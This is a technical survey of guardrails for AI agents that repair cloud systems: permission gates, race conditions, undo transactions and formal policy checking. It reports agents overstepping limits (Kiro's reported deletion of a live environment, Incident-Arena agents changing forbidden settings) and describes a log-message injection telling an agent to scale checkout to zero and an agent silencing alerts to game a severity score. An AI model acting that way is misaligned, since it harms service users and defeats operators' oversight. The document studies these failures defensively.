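On ten recorded faults caused by a bad software update, three Claude models all chose to restore the previous version, as ARBITER's hand-written planner had done. In one version of the live test, the standard Kubernetes autoscaler instead started more copies of the faulty software. ARBITER requires approval for each repair, but the test program automatically approved every plan that passed the checks, so the experiments don't show what a human reviewer would add.

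But an agent with four actions can fix only a few kinds of fault. For example, it couldn't correct the firewall rule that cut off two of the shop's replicas. Each new action needs its own format, limits and checks, and a general tool such as a shell would let the agent bypass them.

### Several gates and no keys

Podala Narasimha's design leaves the agent more freedom and relies on seven layers of controls, including identity, admission control, network restrictions and a tool gateway. In one scenario, an attacker plants a log message telling the agent to reduce the checkout service to zero replicas. The gateway rejects this change if the agent proposes it, and admission control should reject it if the gateway is misconfigured.

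The evaluation is purely qualitative, consisting of four such scenarios and a table that matches each of ten types of threat to at least two layers. Podala Narasimha reports no measurements of attacks stopped or delays added, and proposes disabling the upper layers one at a time to test whether the lower ones work alone. That test matters because two layers may share a weakness, such as relying on the same wrong label. The rules in different layers can also become inconsistent as engineers edit them.

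Keeping credentials away from the agent protects routes that no gate inspects. In Podala Narasimha's design, only the tool programs hold the credentials for changing the cluster. Microsoft gives the agent's virtual machine a placeholder instead of a real credential. The placeholder works for one tool call, one destination and one operation, and expires after use. A proxy outside the machine checks these limits and adds the real credential to the request. The agent can use ordinary command-line tools without holding a lasting credential for the control plane.

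Either design would have helped at PocketOS only if nobody had left another working token in a file that the agent could read.

### The Kiro incident

In mid-December 2025, engineers at AWS let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to a live system. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment" and that a 13-hour interruption followed. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes the newspaper's account. Amazon's AI tools had the same permissions as the engineers using them, and the engineers involved didn't need a second person's approval, which such changes normally required.

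Amazon blames user error, a misconfigured role, and says the same could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It says the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Amazon also told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Amazon calls the newspaper's claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false".

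The two accounts of the December event are compatible on the main point, because Amazon's published statement doesn't address whether Kiro deleted the environment and the Financial Times also reported that permissions were part of the problem. They differ mainly on which mistake was the cause, and each suggests a different guardrail.

If the main problem was the agent's decision, the natural guardrail is a rule that nobody may delete a production environment without a second person's recent approval. The rule has to apply to the deletion itself, because recreating the environment may leave the final state as intended. A runtime monitor could enforce the rule, but it shouldn't rely on Kiro's own permission prompts. Amazon says Kiro asks before acting by default, but that users configure which actions it may take. The provider's permission system would be a better place for the check because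 it covers every route to the control plane.

A rule only for agents would also require Kiro to have its own identity, because the permission system can't distinguish Kiro from an engineer if it acts under the engineer's identity. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* reports that AWS previewed separate identities for agents in December 2026. After the incident, Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access. If that requirement applies to both people and agents, the system doesn't need to tell them apart.

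According to Amazon, the mistake was that somebody had given the role too many permissions. A solver could have caught this before the deletion by comparing the role with a written statement of what it was supposed to allow. With the role corrected, the permission system would have blocked the deletion whether Kiro or the engineer attempted it. But if the engineer's job required permission to delete environments, a correct role would still have allowed Kiro to delete them, and only a rule about the deletion itself could have stopped it.

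## What if the system changes between the check and the action?

At 03:10 the shop's agent asks to delete the old orders database. The gate finds that backup b2 passed its check an hour ago and still exists, so it allows the deletion. A second later a scheduled clean-up job removes b2, and a second after that the provider deletes the database. The gate applied R2 correctly, but the facts had changed by the time the deletion took effect.

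Engineers call this a race between the time of check and the time of use. It is an old problem in operating systems, where an attacker may swap a file after a program has checked it. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, studied the same race in language-model agents. They judged that 56 of 66 office, banking and travel tasks include a step that relies on an earlier reading still being true. With GPT-4o, an average of 1.70 seconds passed between the reading and the step that relied on it, mostly because the model had to interpret the first result before making the next call. Combining the two calls into one tool cut the gap to 0.07 seconds.

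The gap is much longer when an agent plans for several minutes or waits for a person's approval. If relevant changes arrive at random at an average rate λ, the chance of at least one during a gap of length *t* is

1 − e^(−λt)

If something relevant to the repair changes once an hour on average, the chance of a change between the check and the action is 0.05% for a gap of 1.7 seconds, 15% for a ten-minute plan, and 99.8% for a request that waits from three until nine in the morning. The rate is probably higher during an outage, when engineers and automatic repair systems are making changes. A Terraform plan can go out of date in the same way.

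### The October 2025 Amazon outage

A race of this kind took down Amazon's database service DynamoDB in Northern Virginia on the night of 19 October 2025, as AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains. The software responsible was ordinary automation, with no language model.

Customers find DynamoDB through DNS, the directory that turns a service's name into network addresses. A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan listing the addresses each name should return. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, run in separate locations and apply the plans, one name at a time. All three do the same work, so the system keeps running if one fails.

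Before an Enactor starts on a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied. Call the two Enactors involved A and B:

1. A checks its plan, correctly finds that it is newer, and starts work. It then runs into unusual delays and has to retry several names.
2. The Planner produces many newer plans in the meantime.
3. B takes one of the newer plans and quickly applies it to every name.
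4. B starts a clean-up that deletes plans much older than its own.
5. At about the same time, A reaches DynamoDB's main regional name and overwrites B's plan with its old one.
6. B's clean-up deletes A's plan, which is now in use.

At 11:48 pm Pacific time, the main name stopped returning addresses. The Enactors could not repair this because deleting an active plan had blocked all further updates. Engineers restored the records by hand at 2:25 am, but knock-on failures in other AWS services lasted until the following afternoon. Heise's *AWS Outage* lists Amazon's video and music streaming and the messenger Signal among the affected services.

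The Enactors' updates already had a condition attached, but it didn't prevent this race. In a talk that Kazuya published as an automatic transcript, *AWS re:Invent 2025*, DynamoDB engineer Craig Howard explains that an update went through only if the Enactor still held a lock on the name it was changing. The lock kept two Enactors from changing the same name simultaneously, but not from changing it one after the other in the wrong order. If each update had also required its plan to be newer than the one in place, A's update would have failed. AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide and promised to fix the race before turning them back on.

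*TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (Demirbas, 2025) reproduces the race with a model checker. The first version of the model, which ChatGPT had translated from another engineer's, treated an Enactor's work as a single step, so no race could appear. Once Demirbas split the work into receiving a plan, applying it and cleaning up, the model checker found a sequence of steps that deletes the active plan. A proof about an agent's gate can miss a race in the same way if it treats the check and the action as one step but the real system performs them separately.

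### Three guards at the moment of writing

The usual remedy is a *conditional write*, which changes the data only if a stated condition holds. The database evaluates the condition and makes the change as one step, so nothing can alter the item in between. Engineers still have to choose the condition, and Zheng and colleagues compare three choices in their ShiftGuard study. Write s₀ for the state when the agent read the data and s₁ for the state when its write arrives:

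- Block if anything changed: allow the write only if E(s₁) = E(s₀), where E counts every change anywhere in the system.
- Block if the item changed: allow the write only if v(s₁) = v(s₀), where v is the item's version number.
- Re-evaluate the safety condition: allow the write only if P(s₁) is true, where P states what makes the action safe.

In one of their examples, an agent wants to promote a snapshot of some data, making it the official copy. When the agent reads the record, the snapshot has passed validation, nobody has promoted it yet, policy allows the promotion, the data is intact, and the version number is 17. One of three things then happens before the agent's write arrives:

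| Change | Version | Block if anything changed | Block if the item changed | Re-evaluate the condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The snapshot fails validation | 18 | Block | Block | Block |
| An audit updates the record | 18 | Block | Block | Allow |
| A program writes an unrelated note elsewhere | 17 | Block | Allow | Allow |

Only the failed validation makes the promotion unsafe. In simplified form, the guard that re-evaluates the condition looks like this:

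```
UPDATE snapshots SET promoted = true
WHERE id = 'orders-snapshot'
  AND validation = 'passed' AND promoted = false
  AND policy = 'allowed' AND integrity = 'ok';
```

If validation has failed in the meantime, no record matches and the database changes nothing.

The condition can also depend on amounts. *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent waiting for approval to refund £80 under a limit of £100. The agent can still pay if the limit falls to £90, but not if it falls to £50. The version number changes in both cases, so a change in it doesn't show whether the refund is still allowed.

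### The ShiftGuard tests

For the study, first released in September 2026, Zheng and colleagues collected 3,456 proposals for ShiftGuard's sixteen operations from three small models (Qwen3-4B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma4-8B). They replayed each proposal under every guard, so any difference in the results comes from the guards and not from variation in the proposals.

They also built the sixteen operations on PostgreSQL, a widely used database. In the main database test, a script proposed the correct action and a second program changed the data at the worst possible moment. Each method faced 1,600 dangerous changes, 1,600 harmless ones and 320 trials with no change:

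| Method | Dangerous changes that led to an unsafe write | Harmless changes that led to a block |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 100% | 0% |
| Separate check, then an unguarded write | 100% | 0% |
| Block if anything changed | 0% | 100% |
| Block if the item changed | 0% | 80% |
| Re-evaluate the condition | 0% | 0% |

The separate check caught none of the dangerous changes here, because every change came just after it. It therefore let through unsafe writes in 45.5% of all trials, which is the share of trials with a dangerous change. The 80% figure also depends on the mix of cases, since 1,280 of the 1,600 harmless changes altered the item's own record.

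Another test let up to 16 other programs change the data at random times, to better estimate how often the race occurs by chance. With 16 programs and mostly dangerous changes, unchecked writes were unsafe 9.2% of the time when the agent paused for 0.05 seconds and 66.0% when it paused for 0.3 seconds. With a separate check immediately before the write, at most 0.2% of writes were unsafe in any setting. This check removes most accidental races, but someone who can time a change to fall between the check and the write could still get past it.

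In the same test, agents completed less work when the guard blocked too much. In the busiest setting, where 70% of the changes were harmless, agents safely completed 77.8% of their attempts when the guard re-evaluated the condition, 33.5% when it compared version numbers, and 3.5% when it blocked after any change. The 16 programs in that setting together made about 320 changes a second, far more than the shop is likely to see, so a guard that compares version numbers would block less often at the shop.

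Version numbers also have to come from a reliable source. When the guard used the number that the model wrote in its proposal, 4.9% of the replayed proposals led to unsafe writes. All of these came from Phi-4-mini, which wrote a different number from the one it was given in 43.7% of its proposals. If it wrote 18 instead of 17 and a failed validation then raised the real version to 18, the numbers matched and the write went through. There were no unsafe writes when the program that served the data recorded the version itself. Larger models copied the number more reliably, but even Qwen3.5-27B had an unsafe rate of 1.1%. Recording the number outside the model adds almost no overhead.

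A blocked agent may try again. In a test where every retry was unsafe, models repeated the action after 48.2% of blocks when the message contained only a notice that the version had changed and a possibly outdated reading. They repeated it after 1.6% of blocks when the message contained the failed condition and its current value.

### Conditions that nobody wrote down

Re-evaluating the condition works only if the condition is complete. Zheng and colleagues tried five dangers that their conditions didn't mention:

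- Another job starts using a file that the agent is about to delete.
- The approval for a new role expires.
- Somebody promotes a newer snapshot first.
- Another replacement of the same credential is already under way.
- The quota for extra workers runs out.

The guard let all five through in every trial. Comparing version numbers stopped the three that changed the item's own record, although nobody had foreseen them. The new use of the file and the exhausted quota were recorded in other tables, so they got past all three guards.

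Version checks are therefore safer unless engineers are sure they have listed everything that matters, in which case re-evaluating the condition is better. Lyu and colleagues propose a compromise. Their system keeps a pending action if the relevant conditions still hold, but blocks it or makes the agent plan again if something the agent relied on has changed and no precise condition covers it. The shop could treat R2 this way, blocking a database deletion after any change to the database's record except a few that the engineers know are harmless.

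### Rules that span several records or services

Adding the missing condition isn't always enough. Zheng and colleagues extended the guard on file deletions to check whether other jobs were using the file. This worked if the job had already finished registering its use. If the registration was still in progress when the deletion began, the database evaluated the condition on an earlier view of the data, and the deletion went through in all 100 trials. They fixed this by making both programs lock the file's record first, so the deletion had to wait for the registration to finish before checking for other jobs. With the lock, none of the 100 deletions went through, and an ordinary deletion took about 0.2 milliseconds longer. But the fix works only if every program that registers a use takes the same lock.

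A single database can coordinate its own records in this way, but it can't lock a record in somebody else's service. When Zheng and colleagues moved the authorization check to a separate service, 9.1% of all trials ended in an unsafe write, because permission could disappear after the service had approved the action. Lyu and colleagues ran a similar sequence 100 times, lowering the refund limit after the check. A guard that compared only the order's version allowed all 100 refunds, because the order hadn't changed, while a guard that also compared the policy's version refused them all. The second guard required one database to check both records in the same step, which many outside services don't support.

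*Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) suggests reserving whatever the rule depends on before calling an outside service, then releasing it once the outcome is known. Peng and Wu haven't built this for outside services yet. For R2, the gate could ask the provider to make backup b2 undeletable, confirm that b2 still exists, and only then delete the database. If the provider's reply to the deletion never arrives, the gate should keep b2 protected until someone finds out whether the database was deleted.

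### Two changes that are each safe alone

Suppose the shop starts a second agent when two of the three replicas are healthy. Each agent proposes draining a different healthy replica, and both check R3 before either drains one. Each drain on its own would leave one healthy replica, so the gate allows both, and the website goes down. Comparing each replica's version number wouldn't help, because neither agent changed the replica that the other was about to drain.

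Database researchers call this *write skew*. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* defines it as simultaneous changes breaking a rule that none of them could have broken alone. The shield for R3 has the same problem if each agent has its own copy, because the shield's model allows only one drain per turn.

Peng and Wu tested this with a shared budget. In their simplest case, a team has spent 9 of its 10 credits and two agents each transfer one more from different accounts. Both transfers pass the check, bringing the team's total to 11. In a larger test, 256 transfers competed for a budget that had room for 50. Cedar, which received the amount spent so far with each request, let through about 81 on average because those amounts were out of date by the time the money moved. Peng and Wu's system, MasuGate, locks the shared budget from the check until the transfer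 is complete, and allowed exactly 50.

Holding a lock while a person reviews a request could block other work for hours. MasuGate can instead check again after the approval, but in a test with competing transfers, the other transfers had always used up the budget by then, so every approval was wasted. Reserving the money when the request went to the reviewer avoided wasting any approvals and let unrelated transfers continue, though fewer of them finished in time when the system was busy.

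The shop could apply the same idea to R3 with a single permit for taking a replica out of service. An agent would have to take the permit before draining a replica and return it once the replica was healthy again, so two agents could never drain replicas at the same time. An engineer who drains a replica by hand would need the permit too. The permit can't prevent crashes, so the shop would still need the shield.

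## Can undoing changes replace proof in advance?

A proof can show that a repair follows the shop's rules, but not that it will fix checkout. If nobody knows what caused the fault, the agent has to try different repairs. Instead of proving each change safe in advance, the engineers could let the agent try a repair and undo it if things get worse.

The idea comes from databases, where a *transaction* is a group of changes that takes effect completely or not at all. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) applies it to agents that repair cloud systems.

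### How STRATUS decides what to keep

STRATUS has one agent to detect failures, one to diagnose them, one to carry out repairs and one to undo those repairs. Only the repair and undo agents can change the system, and ordinary code controls which agent runs next.

STRATUS gives each state *s* of the system a severity score:

μ(s) = w₁ · alerts + w₂ · broken service agreements + w₃ · unhealthy machines

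A service agreement is a promise to customers, such as a maximum response time. The weights are positive numbers, and the severity is infinite if the whole system is down. If alerts, broken agreements and unhealthy machines had weights of 1, 3 and 5, then two alerts, one broken agreement and one unhealthy machine would give a severity of 2 + 3 + 5 = 10.

Each repair is a transaction:

1. STRATUS records the current state.
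2. The repair agent runs up to 20 commands.
3. STRATUS calculates the severity again. If it is no higher than before, STRATUS keeps the changes. Otherwise the undo agent restores the recorded state.

In one of the paper's examples, the agent moves programs off a server. It stops new programs from starting there, evicts the ones already running, and adjusts the number of replicas. Severity rises from 12 to 18 during the move and then falls to 9. Since 9 is less than 12, STRATUS keeps the changes.

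In another example, the agent shuts down every replica of a service, switches the service to a faulty software image, and starts three replicas again. Severity rises from 15 to 24 to 30, then returns to 15 after STRATUS reverses the changes.

### The guarantee and its proof

Chen and colleagues call their guarantee *transactional no-regression*. If *b* is the severity when STRATUS detects the failure, then severity is at most *b* whenever no repair is in progress. The proof is by induction:

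- At the start, severity is exactly *b*.
- Suppose severity is at most *b* at some later point between repairs. If an agent then only reads logs, severity stays the same.
- If the repair agent makes changes and STRATUS keeps them, the new severity is no higher than the old one, so it is at most *b*.
- If STRATUS reverses the changes, severity returns to its old value, which was at most *b*.

Severity therefore stays at or below *b* after any number of steps. The proof assumes that only one agent changes the system at a time, that undo restores the recorded state exactly, and that every transaction has a limited length.

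STRATUS's proof also assumes that the system never gets worse by itself. If a replica crashes while an agent is reading logs, severity can rise above *b* even though no agent did anything wrong. The shield for R3 does allow for such crashes.

Outside events can also make STRATUS reverse a good change or keep a bad one. Suppose severity is 15 and a good repair lowers it by 4, but an unrelated fault adds 6 before the repair ends. Severity is now 17, so STRATUS reverses the repair. If severity starts at 15 again and a bad change adds 3 while an unrelated fault clears and lowers it by 5, severity falls to 13 and STRATUS keeps the bad change.

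### How well do the assumptions hold?

STRATUS enforces the single-writer assumption with a lock that its own agents share. The lock doesn't stop an engineer or an automatic scaling program from making changes. If an engineer corrects a firewall rule while an agent is making a repair, and STRATUS then restores the old rule, the correction is lost. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes undoing changes when agents work concurrently as an open problem, because reversing one agent's changes may require coordination with the others.

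STRATUS saves the previous state of each object that the agent changes. To undo the changes, it restores these states in reverse order. This suits Kubernetes, where engineers declare the state they want and the software works towards it, so STRATUS can declare the old state again.

But restoring the settings doesn't always restore the system. A restarted replica has lost whatever was in its memory. If a change sets off a retry loop, the resulting overload can continue after the old settings are back. Undo also needs a working control plane, so an agent that locks itself out with a firewall edit can't reverse it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo remains a practical challenge.

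The proof requires only that severity after the undo is no higher than it was before the repair, not that the undo restores the exact earlier state. This makes the guarantee easier to achieve, but an undo that loses data without raising an alert would also satisfy it.

The limit of 20 commands comes from experiments. With GPT-4o, STRATUS solved no problems when limited to three steps and about 54% when limited to ten, and performance leveled off after 15. The limit ensures that a repair eventually ends, but it doesn't restrict the damage, since a single call was enough to delete the data at PocketOS. The shop could also reverse a repair as soon as its severity passes a ceiling, but a ceiling of 17 would have stopped the successful repair in which severity went from 12 to 18 to 9.

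### What the severity score leaves out

A database normally hides a half-finished transaction from its other users, but STRATUS hides intermediate states only from its own agents, so customers are exposed to them. In Chen and colleagues' example of a successful software update, the agent shuts down every replica, installs the new version and starts three replicas. Severity rises from 15 to 22, then falls to 11. STRATUS keeps the update because severity ends lower than it started. At the shop, the same update would break R3.

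The harm from failed repairs also accumulates. STRATUS can retry a repair up to nine times, and in one test it retried at least five times on more than 30% of the problems. Five failed repairs like the one with the faulty image would take the service down five times without violating the guarantee.

The score also counts only what the monitoring system detects. Suppose the shop's agent gets checkout working by opening the production database to the internet. The alerts clear and severity falls, so STRATUS keeps the change, although it breaks R1. STRATUS also keeps changes that leave severity the same, which might include deleting the old orders database if the website no longer uses it. An agent could also lower the score by switching off an alert.

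The result also depends on when STRATUS measures severity. A correct repair can look like a failure if replicas are still starting, and problems from a bad repair may not appear until the next restart.

### Actions that have no undo

An agent cannot undo some actions, such as sending a message, leaking data, or deleting the only copy of a record. Sometimes a *compensating action* can offset the original one, as a refund offsets a mistaken charge. In the *saga* pattern, which database researchers introduced in 1987, each step of a long task has a compensating action, and the system runs these in reverse order if a later step fails.

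*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) warns that compensation can itself fail. It also warns that an agent restored to an earlier state may repeat actions that have already affected the outside world, unless the system keeps a record of them. If the shop's agent emailed customers about the outage and the system then restored it to a point before the email, the agent might email them again.

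STRATUS blocks actions it can't undo or replaces them with ones it can. For example, it blocks the deletion of a Kubernetes namespace (a named group of resources), and it moves files to a backup volume instead of deleting them. It also blocks loops and chains of commands, because its rules can check a single command but not every program the agent could write in a shell.

STRATUS still needs a gate that checks actions in advance and identifies every action that can't be undone. Chen and colleagues concede that their rules may miss some. The *Five-Plane* design would sort actions beforehand by whether the system can compensate for them fully, partly or not at all, and would require explicit permission for the last group. *POLAR* (2026) criticizes STRATUS for building its undo sequence during the repair, which means that nobody can review the sequence in advance.

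*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of memory and state in language-model agents, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. Most of those mechanisms don't reverse effects on the outside world.

### The evidence from STRATUS's own tests

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS in 2025 on repair problems from two benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench. With GPT-4o, it solved 69.2% of the AIOpsLab problems, compared with 46.2% for the next best agent, and 50.0% of the ITBench problems, compared with 9.2%. They also tried removing undo and retries:

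| Version of STRATUS | AIOpsLab problems solved | ITBench problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Undo and retry | 9 of 13 | 9 of 18 |
| Retry without undo | 3 of 13 | 9 of 18 |
| One attempt | 2 of 13 | 2 of 18 |

Undo made a big difference on AIOpsLab, because failed repairs left the system in a state that later attempts could rarely fix. It made no difference on ITBench, where restarting the failing programs was enough to pass eight of the 18 problems. Chen and colleagues admit that restarting might not work for real faults.

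The case for undo therefore rests on six extra problems in a small benchmark. The tests measured success, time, number of steps and cost, but not how much the agents harmed users along the way.

### How repair agents perform now

Clark, Su and colleagues (2026), in *SREGym*, tested newer models on 90 problems in live systems. Several of the researchers had also worked on STRATUS. In half of the runs they added noise, meaning brief, harmless disturbances unrelated to the fault. These are the shares of problems that the agents repaired:

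| Agent and model | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| STRATUS, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.6% | 76.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 63.7% | 61.9% |
| STRATUS, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 41.9% |

Clark and colleagues credit undo and retries for STRATUS's top score in tests without noise. But it led Claude Code by only three points in those tests, and with noise it fell 15 points behind. Unrelated alerts may have raised the severity score and made STRATUS reverse good repairs, although the study didn't test this explanation. With noise, the gap was largest on 13 problems with new kinds of failure, such as disk errors and retry loops, of which STRATUS repaired 30.8% and Claude Code 76.9%.

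*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter test. A repair passes only if the service stays healthy under continued traffic, the repair survives a restart or a repeat of the original trigger, and the agent has changed nothing outside the permitted settings. In 3,000 trials on 20 tasks, the best configuration, which used GPT-6 Astra, passed about 64% of the time.

Agents did a good deal of harm while making repairs. In 448 of the 1,948 failures, the agent changed a setting that the task didn't permit it to change. In 1,638 trials the agent carried out every step of the correct repair, but 672 of these still failed. About half of them failed because the agent stopped before the system had recovered, and most of the others because it broke a safety requirement. In 38 trials, for example, the agent fixed a limit on database connections and then raised it too far.

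STRATUS would keep a change like that if it raised no alert. A gate could block it in advance by comparing one number with the permitted maximum.

Fu and colleagues also cite a test on live PostgreSQL databases in which human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the faults, compared with 17.9% for the best automated method.

Real outages can also overlap. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduced about 60 faults in an hour, with around six active at any time. Each fault lasted four to twelve minutes. No tested method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults before they ended.

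Tian and colleagues measured harm by comparing the number of failed or slow requests with the number in a run where no agent intervened. With Kimi K2.5, five of the nine methods that used a language model made the service worse, one of them by 50%. With GPT-5.6 Luna, eight of the nine made it better, by up to 23%. Small differences may be due to chance, since a method that apparently changed nothing still had 7% less disruption than the run with no agent.

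When six faults are active at once, severity often changes for reasons unrelated to the agent's last repair. STRATUS's rule for keeping changes is least reliable then.

### Dry runs and gradual rollout

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that a proof can't show whether its model of the world omits something important. Adding detail doesn't solve this, because the larger model may have gaps too. The paper recommends exposing a change to real conditions in stages, with stop conditions and a rollback procedure that engineers have already tested.

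A dry run takes few resources and is harmless, but it tests very little of how a change would behave in practice. The Kubernetes server processes the request and returns the result without saving it. This can show that the real server would reject a change, even if the checker's model of the server accepts it. But no new software runs, so a dry run would probably accept the faulty image that raised severity from 15 to 30.

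Engineers can test how software behaves by sending it a copy of live traffic and discarding its responses. They can then release it to a small group of customers and gradually to everyone. For slow responses and other performance problems, both steps provide evidence that a proof usually can't.

Rare faults need a lot of traffic, however. If a new version of checkout fails for one order in 1,000, the chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* orders is

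1 − 0.999ⁿ

That is 39% for 500 orders and 95% for 3,000, and the shop may not get 3,000 orders overnight. A small trial also doesn't protect against a leak, because leaked data can't be taken back, even if it belongs to only 1% of customers. The solver is much better for R1 because it can rule out every forbidden connection before anyone can use one.

### Delayed deletion

Some changes can't be rolled out gradually. The shop can't delete 1% of a database as a trial, but it can delay the deletion, as Railway now does for 48 hours.

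Delayed deletion helps most when the rules omit a fact that makes the deletion dangerous. Suppose an accounting program still reads the old orders database every night, and R2 allows the deletion because someone has verified a backup. If the provider makes the database unreachable immediately but keeps the data for 48 hours, the program fails that night and an engineer can restore the database the next morning. If the database stayed reachable during the delay, the program would keep working until the data was gone.

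A 48-hour delay before a deleted database is permanently erased wouldn't help if only a quarterly report uses the database, because the delay could end before anyone notices it's missing. The agent also must not have permission to shorten the delay or erase the retained copy. And the delay doesn't apply if the agent empties the orders table instead of deleting the database.

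## What if the rule, or the program that checks it, is wrong?

A 48-hour delay gives people a chance to notice a deletion that the rules should have blocked. Finding the mistake in the rules beforehand would be better, but it is hard because a gate can provably enforce a formula that doesn't mean what its author intended.

### Rules that are too weak, too strict or always true

Suppose the shop's engineers agree that the agent may change the firewall only during an outage, and only with an engineer's approval unless the change closes a port. One of them writes this as two permissions, one for approved changes during an outage and one for closing ports:

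Written = (outage ∧ approved) ∨ closes

Intended = outage ∧ (approved ∨ closes)

The written rule is too weak because it lets the agent close ports when nothing is wrong, and closing port 5432 would cut the website off from its database. *RAISE* (Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers, 2026) gives a similar example. A company lets its managers make payments only during business hours and only with an approved invoice, but managers on the corporate network don't need the invoice. If the rule's author writes the network exception as a separate rule, managers on that network can also make payments at night.

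A rule can also be too strict. An engineer who forgot the company's second range of addresses, which begin with 172.16 to 172.31, would write R1 with this definition:

Company(s) = 10.0.0.0 ≤ s ≤ 10.255.255.255

The solver would then report 172.16.4.0 as an outside address, and the gate would block the repair that reconnects the two stranded replicas.

Some rules are true whatever happens. An engineer who wants to protect "production and staging databases" might forbid a deletion when

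environment = production ∧ environment = staging

No database has two environments, so this condition is never true and the rule forbids nothing, not even a trace in which the agent deletes every database. The formula should have used "or", even though "and" was correct in the English version.

Engineers usually hear about an overly strict rule quickly, because it blocks somebody's work. A rule that is too weak or always true can go unnoticed until an agent does what the rule was supposed to prevent.

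### What analysis can find

A solver can detect an always-true rule by searching for a request that the rule forbids and finding none. AWS describes the same confusion of "and" with "or" in a rule that permits refunds to customers who are both gold and platinum. That rule permits nothing, so complaints will expose the mistake. The mistake is more dangerous in a rule that forbids something, because the protection disappears without any sign. AWS's analysis also catches rules that permit everything, such as one that grants a discount if an order is for at least 100 items or for fewer than 100.

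These checks don't require engineers to state what they want, because hardly anyone wants a rule that has no effect. *NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) runs similar checks on temporal-logic formulas that a model translated from English.

Comparing old and new rules can reveal a change that accidentally allows more. In another of AWS's examples, a store gives bulk discounts except on limited-edition products. Somebody narrows the exception to limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. The added condition looks stricter, but an order for 73 limited-edition items now gets a discount that the old rule didn't allow. The analysis shows that the new rules are more permissive for discounts and equivalent for refunds. A person has to decide whether that was intended.

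No analysis can find a rule that nobody thought to write. R1 to R4 don't contradict each other, but none of them stops the agent from deleting the shop's web domain. *AutoCedar* contrasts this kind of gap with memory bugs. A program that writes past the end of its memory crashes under test, whatever the program is for, but user A's access to user B's records is a fault only if somebody has decided that A shouldn't have it. A gate that blocks every action no rule permits, like Amazon's AgentCore gateway, is safer because it also blocks the cases nobody thought of, though a permission can still be broader than its author realized.

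The vocabulary of a rule can be wrong too. In *AutoCedar*'s running example, a musician wants to let band members download the tracks of a new album. If the system records that a user has the role "band member" but not which band they belong to, members of any band can download the tracks, and no later check can detect the mistake. Similarly, if the shop recorded who was a "database owner" without recording which database they owned, the owner of a test database could delete the orders.

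### How often models write the wrong rule

AWS lets administrators describe in plain English which tools an agent may use and under what conditions. A model drafts Cedar policies from the description and revises each draft using the errors that Cedar's validator and analysis find. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a similar loop that starts from an agent's existing instructions and tool descriptions.

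AWS says the feedback "significantly improves" accuracy but gives no figures. The checks also catch only drafts that would be wrong for almost any purpose. To find out how often drafts fail to do what was intended, researchers need a separate statement of what each draft should do.

Zhou and colleagues built 375 test cases, each with a requirement in English and a set of formal checks. Write P for the requests that the policy allows. Within the part of the system that a check covers, it requires one of the following:

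- P ⊆ C, where the ceiling C contains everything the policy may allow.
- F ⊆ P, where the floor F contains everything the policy must allow.
- P ∩ L ≠ ∅, so that the policy allows at least one request in L.

A ceiling catches rules that are too weak. For example, R2's ceiling would let the policy allow the deletion of a production database only if there was a backup check in the last 24 hours. A floor catches rules that are too strict, and could require the policy to let the agent delete staging databases.

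Each model had one attempt per requirement, with no feedback. The two Qwen models had extra training on this task:

| Model | Valid Cedar | Average share of checks passed | Passed every check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.9% | 71.1% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 73.1% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained | 99.2% | 80.8% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, trained | 99.7% | 81.7% | 48.0% |

Even the best models wrote a wrong policy more than half the time, although nearly every policy was valid. Some failures may be disagreements about an ambiguous requirement, because the checks came from an automated process that uses a language model. The Qwen models had an advantage because their training examples came from the same 44 templates as the test.

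Models write much more accurate policies when someone first settles what the requirements mean. *AutoCedar* splits the requirements into small conditions and shows each one in plain English beside the sentence it came from. A reviewer, who may be a person or another model, approves or rejects each condition. The program then calculates the floors and ceilings from the approved conditions, and the model revises its policy until it satisfies them. The resulting policies correctly decided 268 of 270 requests based on documents from healthcare, education and conference management, compared with 109 of 253 when the same model wrote the policies directly. Both counts exclude requests that the system's vocabulary couldn't express.

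Specifications for ordinary programs have similar problems. In *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026), 150 of 189 generated specifications were equivalent to a human-written reference. A judging model accepted seven wrong specifications, and tests on random inputs caught only two of those seven.

*Spec-Harness* (2026) gives an example of a model-written specification that is both too weak and too strict. The program swaps the case of a letter and leaves other characters unchanged. The specification requires only that a lowercase letter become some capital letter, so a program that turned every lowercase letter into "A" would satisfy it. The specification also rules out valid inputs such as "+". A verifier accepted both this specification and an empty one.

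Engineers can expose weak specifications by deliberately breaking the program and counting how many of the faulty versions the verifier rejects. With the model's specification, the verifier rejected 36% of 33 faulty versions, compared with 9% for the empty specification and 94% for an exact one. The shop's engineers could test R2 in the same way with bad deletions, such as one with no backup, one with a backup of the wrong database, and one after somebody has removed the backup.

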